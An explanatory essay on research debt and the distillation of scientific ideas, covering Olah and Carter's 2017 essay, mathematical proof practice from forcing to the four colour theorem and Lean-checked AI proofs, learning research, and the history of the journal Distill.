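# Research debt, the distillation of scientific ideas, and whether AI research output will outrun human understanding

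## How a research result becomes something people understand

Research debt is the work of explaining and digesting results that researchers have left undone, which makes published research hard to understand and build on. The machine-learning researchers Chris Olah and Shan Carter coined the term in 2017. Their remedy was distillation, which means reworking an idea until it is easier to understand, often by changing its concepts, notation or pictures. People complained about the problem long before it had a name, but it has become more pressing now that AI systems produce papers and proofs faster than people can read them, and human understanding may no longer be able to keep up.

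Most of the early argument comes from mathematics, where being right is unusually easy to distinguish from being understood. A proof can be free of errors even if its readers learn nothing from it.

### From discovery to textbook

In 1964 Paul Cohen used a new technique called forcing to prove a theorem in set theory. Hardly anyone understood the proof, but by 1979 graduate students in the field were routinely learning forcing. *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979) describes how results that last tend to become widely understood in a similar way.

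A research result first spreads through conversation. A mathematician with a new proof explains it to colleagues at a blackboard and phones friends in other cities. If they find the idea believable, the mathematician writes a draft. Today the draft is usually a preprint, a paper that its authors post publicly before or without peer review, often on the website arXiv, which opened in 1991.

In peer review, the next step, a journal editor sends the paper to experts in the subject, called referees, who advise whether to publish it. *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (Hiroki Fukui, 2026) is a history of how mathematicians have accepted proofs, written by a forensic psychiatrist as an outsider to the field. According to this history, editors implicitly ask referees whether the argument has gaps, whether the theorem means what the introduction claims, whether it matters, and whether other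 people can read it. Publication then helps decide who gets jobs and prizes.

Refereeing can work very well. When Nick Katz refereed the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that Andrew Wiles had announced in June 1993, his questions exposed a gap, which Wiles and Richard Taylor repaired a year later. But few papers are read that carefully. Vladimir Voevodsky, a leading geometer, discovered that a key lemma in one of his own major papers was false, years after the paper was published. According to Fukui, the error survived because nobody checks a trusted author's hard technical arguments in detail. Acceptance by a journal is therefore imperfect evidence that a result is correct, and weaker evidence that anyone besides the author and the referee has understood it.

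People come to understand research mostly by means other than reading papers. In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, William Thurston estimated that one specialist can often explain a significant new theorem to another in minutes, while a talk to the same specialists takes an hour and the paper, at 15 or 20 pages, takes them hours or days to read. People talking face to face can draw, gesture and ask about the part they missed, whereas the writer of a paper translates ideas into symbols that the reader then tries to translate back.

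Readers who believe a proof restate it in their own terms, and some of the restatements are simpler or more general than the original. Forcing, a technique in set theory, became teachable this way, as other researchers reinterpreted it in algebraic terms, connected it with familiar ideas in logic, generalized it and found uses for the generalizations. Surveys collect such improvements, and students learn them from textbooks. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) writes that a textbook gives a result "its right proof rather than its first proof", and he considers this last step the slowest and most valuable.

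A research result becomes something people understand in three stages. Generation is producing the result, verification is checking that it is correct, and digestion is absorbing it into what people understand and use. The terms come from a 2026 post by Tao about "proof generation, proof verification, and proof digestion". Cohen's discovery of forcing was generation, refereeing is mainly verification, and all the work that turned forcing from a puzzle into a graduate course was digestion. Research debt builds up wherever digestion is left undone.

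### Formal proof and Lean

Ordinary proofs rely on the reader to fill in a lot of missing detail. A formal proof spells out every step in a language that a computer can check. Most of the recent AI proofs use Lean, a proof-checking language that Leonardo de Moura began developing in 2013. Its users share a large library of definitions and theorems called Mathlib. A small program at Lean's core, called the kernel, checks each step against a fixed set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any step breaks them.

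A computer can certify a proof that nobody understands, because checking a step doesn't require knowing why it is there or where the argument is going. Similarly, Tao has remarked that contributors to a shared Lean project can prove a single lemma, or intermediate result, without fully understanding how the whole proof fits together.

In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics and a conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof consisted of about seventeen million lines of Lean code and a four-page note. Dozens of volunteers recompiled the files, separately written checkers found no errors, and by the next day two Lean organizations had certified the result. At that point, as Fukui recounts, nobody had written the argument out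 for human readers, and Alpöge acknowledged that he had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding it.

Lean cannot determine whether a formal statement matches the meaning of the original question. An expert has to compare the two in a statement audit. Small details can matter, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which has no finite value at the point 1. Lean assigns it a value there anyway, which nobody had deliberately chosen. If that value had been zero, an early Mathlib version of the hypothesis would have been false for a trivial reason. Two mathematicians showed that the value is about −0.98, and the current version excludes the point.

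Cosme Llópez (2026) observes in *A Software Infrastructure Proposal for Mathematical Research with AI Agents* that writing formal proofs used to take years of expert work and now takes mostly computing. The effort needed to audit statements and understand what has been proved has not fallen as quickly.

### The four colour theorem

Mathematicians faced a milder form of this situation fifty years ago. The four colour theorem says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two countries that share a border have the same colour. Francis Guthrie conjectured it in 1852. Alfred Kempe published a proof in 1879 that was accepted for eleven years, until Percy Heawood found an error that invalidated it. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the theorem with a computer in 1976.

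Appel and Haken argued by contradiction. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest such map. They listed nearly 2,000 arrangements of neighbouring countries and showed that this map must contain at least one of them. They also showed that any arrangement on the list could be replaced with something smaller, leaving a smaller map that still needs five colours. This contradicts the assumption that the original map was the smallest, so no map needs five colours.

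Appel and Haken did the first half by hand, examining about 10,000 cases. The second half took most of 1,200 hours of computer time, according to Robin Wilson's history of the proof. They estimated that checking the output for one of the harder arrangements would take a person about five years, working 40 hours a week.

The proof nonetheless had an unusually thorough review. Kenneth Appel's daughter Laurel went through 700 pages of working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. On 22 July 1976, Appel and Haken sent preprints to everyone in the field. They wanted the best possible referees, and agreed with the journal's editor on Frank Allaire, a rival who had nearly finished his own solution, for the computer part and Jean Mayer for the part done by hand. Kenneth Appel spent much of a sabbatical in France going through the latter with Mayer step by step. By the time the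 paper appeared in December 1977, the list had shrunk from 1,936 arrangements to 1,482. Mathematicians greeted the result with enthusiasm, scepticism and some outright rejection, but Wilson judges that the most common reaction was disappointment.

Accounts differ on why Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem was controversial. Thurston thought the controversy had little to do with doubts about the proof. People already knew the theorem was true, and they wanted to understand why. But Robertson, Sanders and colleagues reported real doubt about the proof's validity in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1994). They had tried to read it in 1993 and very soon gave up. They doubted it partly because nobody could verify the computer's part by hand. They were more troubled by the part meant for human readers, which was so complicated and tedious that, as far as they knew, no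 one had ever independently checked all of it.

Four experts spent a year making their own proof of the four-colour theorem "for our own peace of mind". It used the same general approach as the earlier proof, with 633 arrangements, and still needed a computer. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal version in Coq, a proof assistant comparable to Lean. Thurston was probably too quick to set correctness aside, since the four experts took such trouble over it. After 2005 there was little left to doubt, but a list of hundreds of cases still gives a reader hardly any idea why four colours are enough, which was Thurston's concern.

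### Proofs as messages

Some computer scientists hoped to prove formally that a program meets its specification, and then to trust the program as people trust a theorem. In a 1979 paper, De Millo and colleagues argued that these computer scientists misunderstood mathematics. People come to trust a theorem, they said, by hearing the proof, restating it, generalizing it and using it, and a formal verification is too long and too dull for any of that. "Verifications are not messages", they wrote, and a reader can only believe them blindly or not at all.

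De Millo and colleagues described two groups of topologists, one American and one Japanese, who announced contradictory results about the same object. The groups exchanged proofs, and neither could find a mistake in the other's. Opinion shifted toward the American result only after a third group produced a proof that agreed with it. Attention was already scarce. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam estimated that his colleagues published 200,000 theorems a year, and De Millo and colleagues added that most of these are ignored and only a tiny fraction are ever understood and believed by a sizable group.

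The computer scientist Leslie Lamport replied to "Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs" in a letter to the editor. He thought some of the paper's observations were excellent and some of its conclusions wrong. In his view, it attacked an unrealistic idea of verification that only the most naive supporters of verification held. Later events have also weakened the paper's case that formal proof is infeasible. It claimed that for almost all theorems no formal deduction "ever took place or ever will", but in September 2026 Claude finished a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in eleven days. Believing such a proof is not blind faith when anyone can rerun the check. The paper's point that people need to digest proofs has held up better, because millions of lines that no one reads cannot enter anyone's thinking until somebody turns them into something people can understand.

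Mathematicians have seldom earned much honour by explaining other people's results. G. H. Hardy, a leading English mathematician of the early twentieth century, wrote in his autobiography that "exposition, criticism, appreciation, is work for second-rate minds." David Bessis, a mathematician who left the profession to found a company, argues in *The fall of the theorem economy* (2026) that Hardy's remark still works as an honour code, under which the best jobs go to whoever proves the hardest theorems. Bessis grants that the code was useful, because a solved conjecture was easy to judge and was good evidence that its solver had found new ideas.

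Bessis announced what he considers his best theorem as a remark at the bottom of the last slide of a conference talk, and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped that a younger mathematician would do it, but he now thinks that by claiming the result he removed anyone else's reason to bother.

### Thurston's two fields

Thurston's essay, the best-known reply to that code, answered Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had proposed in 1993 that mathematicians label speculative results and keep them apart from rigorous ones. Thurston objected that their scheme still measured progress in theorems. "What we are producing is human understanding", he wrote. He listed seven ways to think about the derivative, including as a slope, a speed, a rule for manipulating symbols and what one sees through an ever stronger microscope. Someone who knows the subject moves between them, but the differences start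 to disappear when an author translates them into precise formal definitions, unless the author works hard to preserve them.

In their *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, Jaffe and Quinn admired Thurston's essay but thought it steered away from their main concerns, which were honest labelling and proof in the written record. They thought the understanding he described was the kind a teacher might want to give students. Thurston also doesn't speak for the whole profession. *As Thurston Says*, a critique of how writers on education quote famous mathematicians, reviews evidence that mathematicians' opinions about their own practice are diverse and unstable.

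Thurston's best evidence came from his own career. As a graduate student he began working on foliations, which are, roughly, ways of slicing a space into layers. He quickly proved dramatic results and wrote them up in what he later called a "conventional, formidable mathematician's style", for readers who already shared his background. Within a couple of years people were leaving the field. Mathematicians advised one another to stay out because Thurston was cleaning it out, and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing it. He thought interesting questions remained, but that his papers had made the subject too hard to enter and newcomers could see little credit left to earn.

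Thurston handled his next subject, the geometry of three-dimensional spaces, differently. Almost nobody had the background for it at first. He wrote notes for a graduate course, trying to convey how he really thought, and sent them every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. Many groups ran seminars on the notes, and they typically thanked him but added that they had spent three weeks working out the details of one section. At a workshop in 1980, he found that he could explain parts of his main proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the topologists needed the longer explanation. He also held back some proofs he knew, which left other people room to find their own. The field was thriving when he wrote the essay.

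This comparison rests on Thurston's own recollection of two subjects. He both explained more and claimed less, leaving more credit for others, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of the two changes. His explanations also did not get everything across. The papers in which he gave the substance of his proof drew almost no response, and few people worked through the harder sections of the notes until much later. Thurston concluded that mathematicians had mostly wanted to learn his ways of thinking and had needed the proof itself much less.

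## The 2017 essay that named research debt

Olah and Carter published *Research Debt* (2017) on 22 March, two days after announcing Distill, a journal for clear explanations of machine learning. Both worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. In the announcement, *Distill: Supporting Clarity in Machine Learning* (2017), they wrote that developing notations, analogies and explanations isn't "a minor side project" of science, and the essay gives their reasons.

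The essay is short, and Distill's guide for authors classifies it as commentary, the journal's label for non-technical essays. Olah wrote most of it and Carter drew the illustrations. Olah was already a popular explainer whose average blog post had more than 100,000 readers. Olah and Carter argue from comparisons, a formula in a footnote and their own experience of research, and they report no experiment or survey. Their references include Thurston's essay and a beginner's guide to forcing.

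### A mountain of debt

Olah and Carter compare reaching the frontier of a research subject to climbing a mountain. Newcomers have to work through what earlier researchers did, learn their techniques and build intuition. At the top they add a stone, which makes the mountain a little higher for whoever comes next. Mathematics now has so many steep peaks that nobody could climb them all in a lifetime.

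Researchers tend to treat the climb to understanding a field as a rite of passage, and they take its length as a measure of how much the field has achieved. Olah and Carter called the climb "a mountain of debt" rather than progress. They thought outstanding tutorials, reviews and textbooks, which most subjects lack, could make the climb far easier.

"Research Debt" takes the word "debt" from programmers, who talk about technical debt when they take shortcuts that get software finished sooner but cause trouble later. Managers talk about institutional debt when an organization grows quickly and picks up bad practices. Both kinds are easy to build up and hard to get rid of.

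Olah and Carter listed four forms of research debt, and the online forum LessWrong quotes the full list on its page about distillation. One is poor exposition, where an important idea has no good explanation and everyone who needs it has to struggle. Thurston's early papers on foliations are an example. Another is undigested ideas, which are still as rough as when someone discovered them and lack the analogies and language that would make them easy to understand. Forcing was like this in 1964.

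Bad abstractions and notation survive because a field often gets stuck with whichever version came first. Olah and Carter's examples are the electron and pi. An object with extra electrons has a negative charge because scientists chose which charge to call positive long before anyone discovered the electron. Students therefore learn that the current in a wire flows in the opposite direction to the electrons. The complaint about pi is that a full turn is 2π, so a quarter turn is π/2. With a constant equal to 2π, a quarter turn would be a quarter of the constant.

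The last form is noise. Many papers compete for attention, and a reader who wants a one-sentence summary of a paper often has to struggle through all of it. Authors add to the noise by advertising to everyone to reach the few who might be interested, and institutions add to it by rewarding people for publishing a lot. Olah and Carter thought experts experience research debt mainly as noise. Better writing would help readers dismiss an irrelevant paper sooner, but it wouldn't reduce the number of papers.

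According to the essay, people rarely notice any of this because it is normal. They are so used to mediocre explanations that they assume explanations can't get much better, and they treat an excellent one as a miracle.

### Interpretive labor

Olah and Carter defined research debt as "the accumulation of missing interpretive labor". Topos Institute's *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025) used the same definition and described machine learning as especially vulnerable to research debt because new methods were arriving quickly and the field had no authoritative sources.

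The term interpretive labor comes from the anthropologist David Graeber, who was writing about power. In *Dead zones of the imagination*, Graeber (2012) argued that people who can get their way by force don't need to understand the people they control. The weaker side has to keep imagining how things look to the stronger side, which he called interpretive labor. One of his examples is American situation comedy of the 1950s, in which men constantly joked that women were impossible to understand. The women never seemed to have trouble understanding the men, which they had to do because most of them had little income of their own.

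Olah and Carter took the idea from a blog post, Elizabeth Van Nostrand's *Interpretive Labor* (2015). Van Nostrand broadened it to include the effort speakers make to be easier to understand. When someone joins a field, either they learn the jargon or the experts slow down and explain it. Writing comments in code is interpretive labor too, because it saves work for the next person. Van Nostrand kept Graeber's point about power, observing that people with less status usually do this work for people with more.

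In 2018 Van Nostrand added a correction to the post, which had mixed up cases where understanding solves the whole problem, such as a strong accent, with cases where a problem remains afterwards. A child who understands why a bully apologizes badly still has to deal with the bully. Similarly, explaining a weak research result clearly doesn't make the result any stronger.

Olah and Carter kept the two-sided definition and left out the politics. In their version, the explainer and the audience divide a fixed amount of work. The explainer can take great care and leave the audience little to do, or do the minimum and leave the audience to struggle. This treats the problem as one of efficiency and hides the differences in status that Graeber's version would bring out. A famous researcher whose results everyone needs can write obscurely and still find readers, while a graduate student probably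 can't. So the people best placed to explain a field's central ideas may be under the least pressure to do it.

### The cost formula

An explanation usually has one author and many readers. The author's effort doesn't grow with the number of readers, but the total effort spent understanding the explanation does. Olah and Carter calculated that saving each of Olah's 100,000 readers one second would save about 30 hours in total.

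The footnote applies the same reasoning to researchers who are all trying to understand one another. Suppose there are N of them, and each has one idea to explain. Each spends *a* hours writing an explanation, then *b* hours understanding each of the other N − 1 ideas. The cost to each researcher, in hours, is

*a* + *b*(N − 1)

Olah and Carter wrote this more roughly as *a* + *b*N, since they were interested in how the effort grows. They gave no figures, so the ones here are invented to illustrate the formula. In one version of a field, researchers spend 10 hours on each explanation, and a colleague needs 2 hours to understand it. In another, they spend 40 hours, and a colleague needs half an hour.

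| Researchers in the field | Hours each, with quick explanations | Hours each, with careful explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 42 |
| 21 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 208 | 89.5 |

In a group of five, careful explanation takes more time than it saves. The two versions break even at 21 researchers, when each researcher spends 30 extra hours writing and saves an hour and a half on each of 20 colleagues. At 100 researchers, careful explanation takes each person less than half as much time as the other version.

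The formula also implies a limit on how large a field can get before its members can't keep up with one another's work. Researchers with 200 hours to spare could keep up with a field of 96 people if everyone explained their work quickly, or 321 if everyone explained it carefully. Olah and Carter argued that beyond that point people cope by specializing, and the field breaks up. They noted a similarity to Frederick Brooks's argument in *The Mythical Man-Month* that adding programmers can slow a software project down because everyone has more colleagues to coordinate with.

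All this assumes that everyone reads everyone, which doesn't happen in any large field. If each researcher studies only ten colleagues' ideas, the quick version takes 30 hours and the careful version 45, whether the field has 50 members or 5,000. De Millo and colleagues thought mathematicians ignore most published theorems. For a paper with a handful of serious readers, 30 extra hours of explaining would take more time than it saved.

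However, the number of readers depends partly on how good the explanation is. Thurston thought his papers on foliations had driven people out of the subject. The formula doesn't count people who gave up, so it would have understated the value of a better explanation.

It also uses the same *b* for every reader, although Thurston found that topologists and analysts needed very different amounts of explanation. Olah and Carter offered no evidence about how much reading time an extra hour of explaining saves. The extra hour is worthwhile with the invented figures, but with less favourable ones the break-even point could be in the hundreds.

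The formula is more convincing as an account of why explanations stay bad. Suppose one researcher in the field of 100, where everyone explains quickly, spends 40 hours on an explanation instead of 10. The other 99 save 148.5 hours between them, but the researcher gets none of that time back and is 30 hours behind on the next paper. This is true even though everyone would be better off if they all spent the 40 hours.

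### Digestion and polish

Olah and Carter thought better writing wouldn't be enough to clear the debt, because the ideas themselves are often underdeveloped. They called research debt "a communal messiness of thought". Some researchers understand a much more developed version of an idea than anyone has published, partly because traditional journals often wouldn't publish it.

Olah and Carter compared notation, pictures and abstractions to the user interface of a computer program. A better interface helps experts as well as beginners, because experts use it to think too. When people can't explain an idea well, it is often because they don't understand it as well as they could.

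A good explanation may therefore have to change the idea, and Olah and Carter thought that this could take as much effort and understanding as the original discovery. They concluded that one person writing a textbook can't clear a field's debt, because nobody has the energy to rework every idea from scratch. They also concluded that researchers can't hand the work to less skilled people.

The essay asserts this without comparing any cases. Forcing fits the claim well, since the reworking that made it teachable was research in its own right. The four colour theorem is less encouraging, because Robertson and colleagues' simpler proof still didn't show readers why four colours are enough. Skilled people can therefore rework a result thoroughly without making it much easier to understand.

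*Research debt, double distilled* (2017), a sympathetic response by Lucy Keer, a blogger with a doctorate in physics, is more optimistic about small efforts. Keer agrees that excellent explainers are probably rare, but thinks that improving on current explanations is "a very, very easy target". In Keer's view, anyone with half-decent notes on a badly explained topic can tidy them up and put them online.

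Both views can be right, because they apply to different forms of debt. Tidying notes will often fix poor exposition, but it won't help much when nobody has yet found a good way to think about the idea.

Keer also questioned the mountain metaphor, writing that people who like to distill ideas aren't climbers. They cross the same ground again and again to understand it, and have little interest in who reaches the top first. Keer suspected that working this way could produce original research as well as refine what others had found.

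### Why so few researchers do it

Olah and Carter considered a cynical explanation for the shortage of distillers, which is that researchers want their work to look difficult. An obscure paper can hide a dull result or one that nobody can reproduce, and it can slow down competitors. They accepted that such motives exist but thought a simpler problem mattered more. Most good researchers they knew weren't trying to be obscure, but it wasn't worth their while to take time away from getting new results. They conceded in a footnote that other fields might be different, "or I'm not cynical enough".

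They also rejected the idea that researchers dislike explaining. They wrote that many people want to do it, but an aspiring distiller has no career path, nowhere to train and few role models. They thought the deeper problem was that the research community doesn't count this work as a real contribution. A related complaint on Distill's website was that researchers who produce something unconventional often get no credit until they wrap it in an ordinary "proxy" paper, which multiplies the work.

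For example, after finishing a thesis, Keer used to say "I love physics but I'm bad at research", and wanted only to get out of academia. Research distillation turned out to be fairly close to what Keer had wanted to do instead.

Some early reactions suggested that explainers might get too much credit. In *Distill and 'fairness' in AI research*, posted the day the essay appeared, James Mullenbach (2017) mentioned a worry that people could "steal" citations by explaining a result better than the original paper had. A reader of Keer's post said, more cheerfully, that many things have several discoverers and the fame goes to the one who explains them best.

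Olah had benefited from this kind of recognition. He and Carter answered in another footnote that support for distillers exists but is informal, unreliable and hard for outsiders to see. Their reply is fair, because a few celebrated explainers can do very well in a field where nobody would advise a student to become one.

Mullenbach liked the project but questioned who could afford it. Companies already had more computing power than universities and were also more likely to hire people just to explain and visualize research. Better web tools would make diagrams easier to produce, but someone would still need time to think of the analogies.

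The evidence for blaming a lack of careers in explaining research is thin. Olah and Carter relied on the researchers they knew, and people who admire a well-known explainer are more likely than most to want to explain things. Bad motives and missing careers are also hard to separate, because a researcher who neglects explanation to publish more is responding to incentives too. The distinction still affects which remedy would work. If authors merely lack time, paying other people to explain their work should help, and the authors will probably cooperate, but authors who benefit from being obscure have less reason to cooperate.

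### Is it really a debt?

Simon Willison (2023), linking to Avery Pennarun's essay *Tech debt metaphor maximalism*, likes the metaphor of technical debt because it implies that some debt is fine if people are strategic about how much they take on and how quickly they repay it. Olah and Carter similarly wrote that young ideas naturally start out in debt, like early prototypes in engineering, and that the trouble comes when researchers publish them and stop there.

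Neither Keer nor Mullenbach objected to the word "debt", but there are grounds for objecting. A lender agrees to a loan, and the borrower has to repay it. Someone who writes an unreadable paper gets a publication, while the extra work of understanding it falls on readers who never agreed to it, including some who were still at school when the paper came out. Technical debt is less one-sided, because the team that took the shortcut often has to maintain the program afterwards.

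Pollution may be a better comparison than debt. A factory that dumps waste in a river saves money, and people downstream are left with dirty water. Borrowers have their own reasons to clear a debt, but polluters usually need a rule, a payment or someone else to clean up. Olah and Carter's proposals fit pollution better, since they wanted the community to support people who would distill research, rather than insisting that authors do it themselves.

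Much research also never needs distilling. Some results are wrong, better ones replace others, and a great many have no further use. An obscure paper does no further harm once people stop trying to read it, just as badly written code does no harm in a program that nobody runs. Distilling everything a field has published would waste most of the effort. The cost formula suggests concentrating on the ideas with the most readers, but researchers often can't tell in advance which ideas will matter, and the noise that Olah and Carter complained about makes it harder to find out.

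The metaphor does fit how the problem grows. Keer pointed out that technical debt tends to compound, and undigested research can do the same. If a hard paper depends on an earlier hard paper, a newcomer has to get through both, and the second may rest on a misunderstanding of the first.

Only part of the difficulty of learning a field is research debt. Some subjects would be difficult even with perfect explanations, because there is a lot to learn and the parts depend on one another.

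### Do learners need to struggle?

At one extreme of the essay's trade-off, an explainer makes a subject so easy to understand that the audience doesn't notice it could have been hard. Some teachers doubt that this is possible. The programmer Brent Yorgey argued against it in a 2009 blog post and again in *Monads are not like burritos* (2025).

Monads are a way of structuring computations in programming languages such as Haskell, and they are notoriously hard for beginners. Yorgey imagined a programmer called Joe who finally understands monads and decides that they are like burritos. Joe writes a tutorial that explains the analogy but leaves out the technical details, which he thinks would scare readers. But Joe came to understand monads by working through those details, and readers who skip them don't gain the same understanding. Yorgey thinks people usually learn best by grappling with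 concrete examples first, and that analogies help only alongside them.

Experiments on teaching partly support this. *Problem-Solving Followed by Instruction*, an ETH Zurich study that pools earlier research, compared students who tried a problem before the teacher explained the topic with students who heard the explanation first. Those who tried the problem first did significantly better. Their advantage was larger when teachers kept closely to the productive failure method, in which students attempt problems they can't yet solve and then get the explanation.

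The finding has limits. According to Tech & Learning's *Study: Productive Failure a Success in Education*, second- and fifth-grade pupils didn't benefit in the same way as older students. Explaining first worked just as well for learning a procedure, such as computing a standard deviation. Trying first seemed to help more when students had to understand why the procedure worked or use it on a different kind of problem. Some psychologists also argue that the explanation should come first when the material has many parts that make sense only together, and a lot of research is like that.

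A related experiment casts doubt on explanations that feel effortless. In *Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning*, Deslauriers and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned students in introductory college physics either to lectures by experienced, highly rated instructors or to classes where they worked actively on the material. Both groups had the same content and handouts. The active students learned more, but the lecture students felt they had learned more. The researchers got the same result the following semester, according to The Hechinger Report's *College students often don't know when they're learning*. Almost 150 Harvard undergraduates took part in all, and they found the lectures more enjoyable and easier to follow.

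In *Are students learning as much as they think they are?*, Deslauriers and McCarty recommend telling students that mental struggle is a sign of deep learning. In the randomized trial *Active Versus Passive Learning in Large-Group Sessions in Medical School*, medical students felt they learned more from the active sessions. The researchers suggest that people who already have a degree and a year of medical school may be better at assessing their own learning, although the difference could also come from the material.

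These experiments tested students in classrooms, not researchers reading papers. They are also a poor defence of obscure writing. In productive failure, a teacher chooses a problem worth struggling with and then explains the answer. A reader who spends a week working out what an undefined symbol means has struggled with the wrong thing, and may never get the explanation. Thurston's lecture notes seem closer to the ideal, since they explained his thinking and still left readers plenty to work out.

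The physics experiment creates a problem for judging distillation by its popularity, because readers who enjoy a beautiful explanation and say they finally understand the subject may be mistaken. A better test would be to ask them to use the idea on something new.

### Explaining an idea too soon

One advantage of explaining an idea soon after understanding it is that the writer can still remember what was confusing. Another is that the writer may still want to explain it. In the comments under *Research debt, double distilled*, Keer admitted to losing interest in explaining an intuition soon after acquiring it, because it then seems obvious and probably known to everyone else. Keer noted that Kalid Azad, who runs the mathematics site BetterExplained, started it as a student still figuring the ideas out.

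An early explanation can stick even when it is wrong. This follows from Olah and Carter's own complaint about notation, since the names for electric charge have outlasted any reason for choosing them. A vivid picture could do more damage than a dull paper because more people will remember it. A very popular guide to forcing in 1965 might have fixed Cohen's original version in people's minds before anyone found a better one.

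Something like this happened to Yorgey, who chose burritos as an obviously silly comparison to parody the tutorials he disliked. Other people turned it into a webcomic, a mock research paper and a piece of software. By 2025 he was coming across people who thought the analogy was helpful, so he wrote *Monads are not like burritos* to try to dissuade them. He pointed out that many monads, unlike burritos, have nothing inside that you can unwrap and take out. Combining two layers of a monad also merges their effects, but nobody can easily merge a burrito with another burrito inside it. The analogy works perfectly only for the identity monad, which does nothing.

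## The journal Distill, 2017 to 2021: how it worked and why it paused

With Distill, Olah and Carter tried to create the career path they thought explainers of research lacked. Universities already gave academic credit for journal articles. The founders reasoned that if a real journal published explanations, interactive diagrams and visualizations, the people who made them would get credit too, and more researchers would do this kind of work.

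Distill therefore took on the formal features of a journal. It had peer review and a serial number registered with the Library of Congress, and each article had a permanent identifier that other papers could cite. Michael Nielsen, a member of its steering committee, expected that having articles indexed in Google Scholar would help authors get credit.

Olah also had personal reasons. His blog had been read more than two million times, but in a post explaining why he was leaving it for Distill, Olah (2017) admitted to a lot of insecurity about this work. He thought his main contribution was being able to draw as well as understand machine learning, and explaining other people's discoveries felt secondary in a research field. The idea of research debt was his answer to that worry. He also wanted a neutral place to publish with others, because the owner of a personal blog gets most of the credit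 and a company's blog excludes collaborators from elsewhere.

### Format, review and prize

Distill articles were web pages, free to read and reuse, with no word limit. They could present new research, explain existing research, comment on science or introduce a dataset or tool. Authors used a template that handled styling, footnotes and citations, and anyone else could use it too. Distill's guide for authors warned that a good article often took more than 100 hours, and suggested that before submitting, people consider whether they were willing to spend that long.

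Peer review took place on GitHub, a website where programmers store code and discuss problems with it. An editor took one to four weeks to decide whether a submission looked suitable, and outside reviewers then had about one to three months. When Distill accepted an article, it published the reviews and every earlier draft. Readers could still raise problems after publication, and if the author ignored a serious one, Distill could display it in the article's margin.

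Distill's reviewers filled in a worksheet, scoring from 1 to 5 the article's writing, its diagrams, its readability given the difficulty of the topic, and whether the evidence supported its claims. One question was how well the article assessed its own limitations and whether a lay person would understand them. The worksheet also included an instruction to treat a better explanation of a known idea as an important contribution.

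The most unusual part of the process was the help authors received. Few researchers can design interactive graphics, so the editors worked with authors on their diagrams, structure and prose. The editors were all unpaid and did this on top of their jobs as researchers.

Distill did not accept articles substantially similar to ones formally published elsewhere. The editors worried that people would otherwise see it as a place for blog posts accompanying "real" papers. The policy protected the journal's standing, but it made Distill riskier for the authors its editors most wanted to help. A graduate student who needed a conference paper had to choose between that and a Distill article, or do enough work for both.

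A separate prize was meant to reward good explanations wherever they appeared. Olah contributed $25,000 of the $125,000 endowment, and the rest came from Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jeff Dean of Google, the AI company DeepMind and the Open Philanthropy Project, a grantmaker. According to Distill's prize page, each winner would receive $10,000, and the first decisions were due by the end of February 2018. Open Philanthropy wrote in *Distill Prize for Clarity in Machine Learning* that it hoped to encourage researchers to understand their systems fully, which might make harmful side effects less likely.

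The prize attracted 59 submissions, several of which were lecture series with many hours of material, and the organizers had no good way to assess them. By August 2018 they still hadn't chosen a winner. They partly blamed their own perfectionism and hoped to finish by Thanksgiving.

### What the momentum article let readers do

The editors' favourite example of what Distill could do was *Why Momentum Really Works*, which Gabriel Goh published in 2017. It is about a method for training machine-learning models. Training usually means adjusting a model's numerical settings, a little at a time, to reduce its errors. The simplest method, gradient descent, always moves in the direction that reduces the error fastest, like a walker who always takes the steepest way down a hill. If *w* stands for the settings, ∇*f*(*w*) for the slope at that point and α for the step size, then each step is

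*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − α∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

This works badly in a long, narrow valley. The steepest way down points mostly across the valley, so the walker bounces between its sides and makes little progress along it. Momentum gives the method a short-term memory, *z*:

*z*ₖ₊₁ = β*z*ₖ + ∇*f*(*w*ₖ)

*w*ₖ₊₁ = *w*ₖ − α*z*ₖ₊₁

The number β controls how much of the previous movement carries over into the next step. When β is zero, the method is ordinary gradient descent. People usually compare momentum to a heavy ball rolling downhill, which smooths out the bouncing and picks up speed. Goh thought this comparison was correct but left a lot unexplained, including why momentum creates oscillations of its own.

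The article opens with a figure that has sliders for α and β, so readers can change them and see what path the method takes. Goh then turns to a simpler, bowl-shaped problem, in which the error splits into parts, one for each direction. Each step of gradient descent multiplies each part by 1 − αλ, where λ measures how sharply the bowl curves in that direction.

One figure uses three directions, with λ equal to 0.01, 0.1 and 1. With a step size of 1, the error in the steepest direction disappears in a single step, but 99% of the error in the shallowest direction remains. As a reader drags the step-size slider to the right, the shallowest error shrinks faster, but once the step size passes 2, the steepest error grows at every step and the method fails. The best setting is 1.98, where both errors shrink by about 2% a step.

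Momentum does far better on the same problem. Goh's formulas depend on κ, the largest λ divided by the smallest, which is 100 here. With the best settings, each step eventually multiplies the error by

- (κ − 1)/(κ + 1) = 99/101, or about 0.98, for gradient descent
- (√κ − 1)/(√κ + 1) = 9/11, or about 0.82, for momentum

At those rates, gradient descent takes about 230 steps to reduce the error by a factor of 100, and momentum takes about 23. Another figure treats momentum as a weight on a spring. Changing β changes the damping, and the reader can see whether the weight swings back and forth or returns slowly to rest.

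With the sliders, readers can guess where the method will break down and then check, much as students in the teaching experiments attempt a problem before someone explains the answer. Readers can also try combinations that Goh hadn't thought of. A PDF could include all these equations, but only snapshots at settings Goh had chosen.

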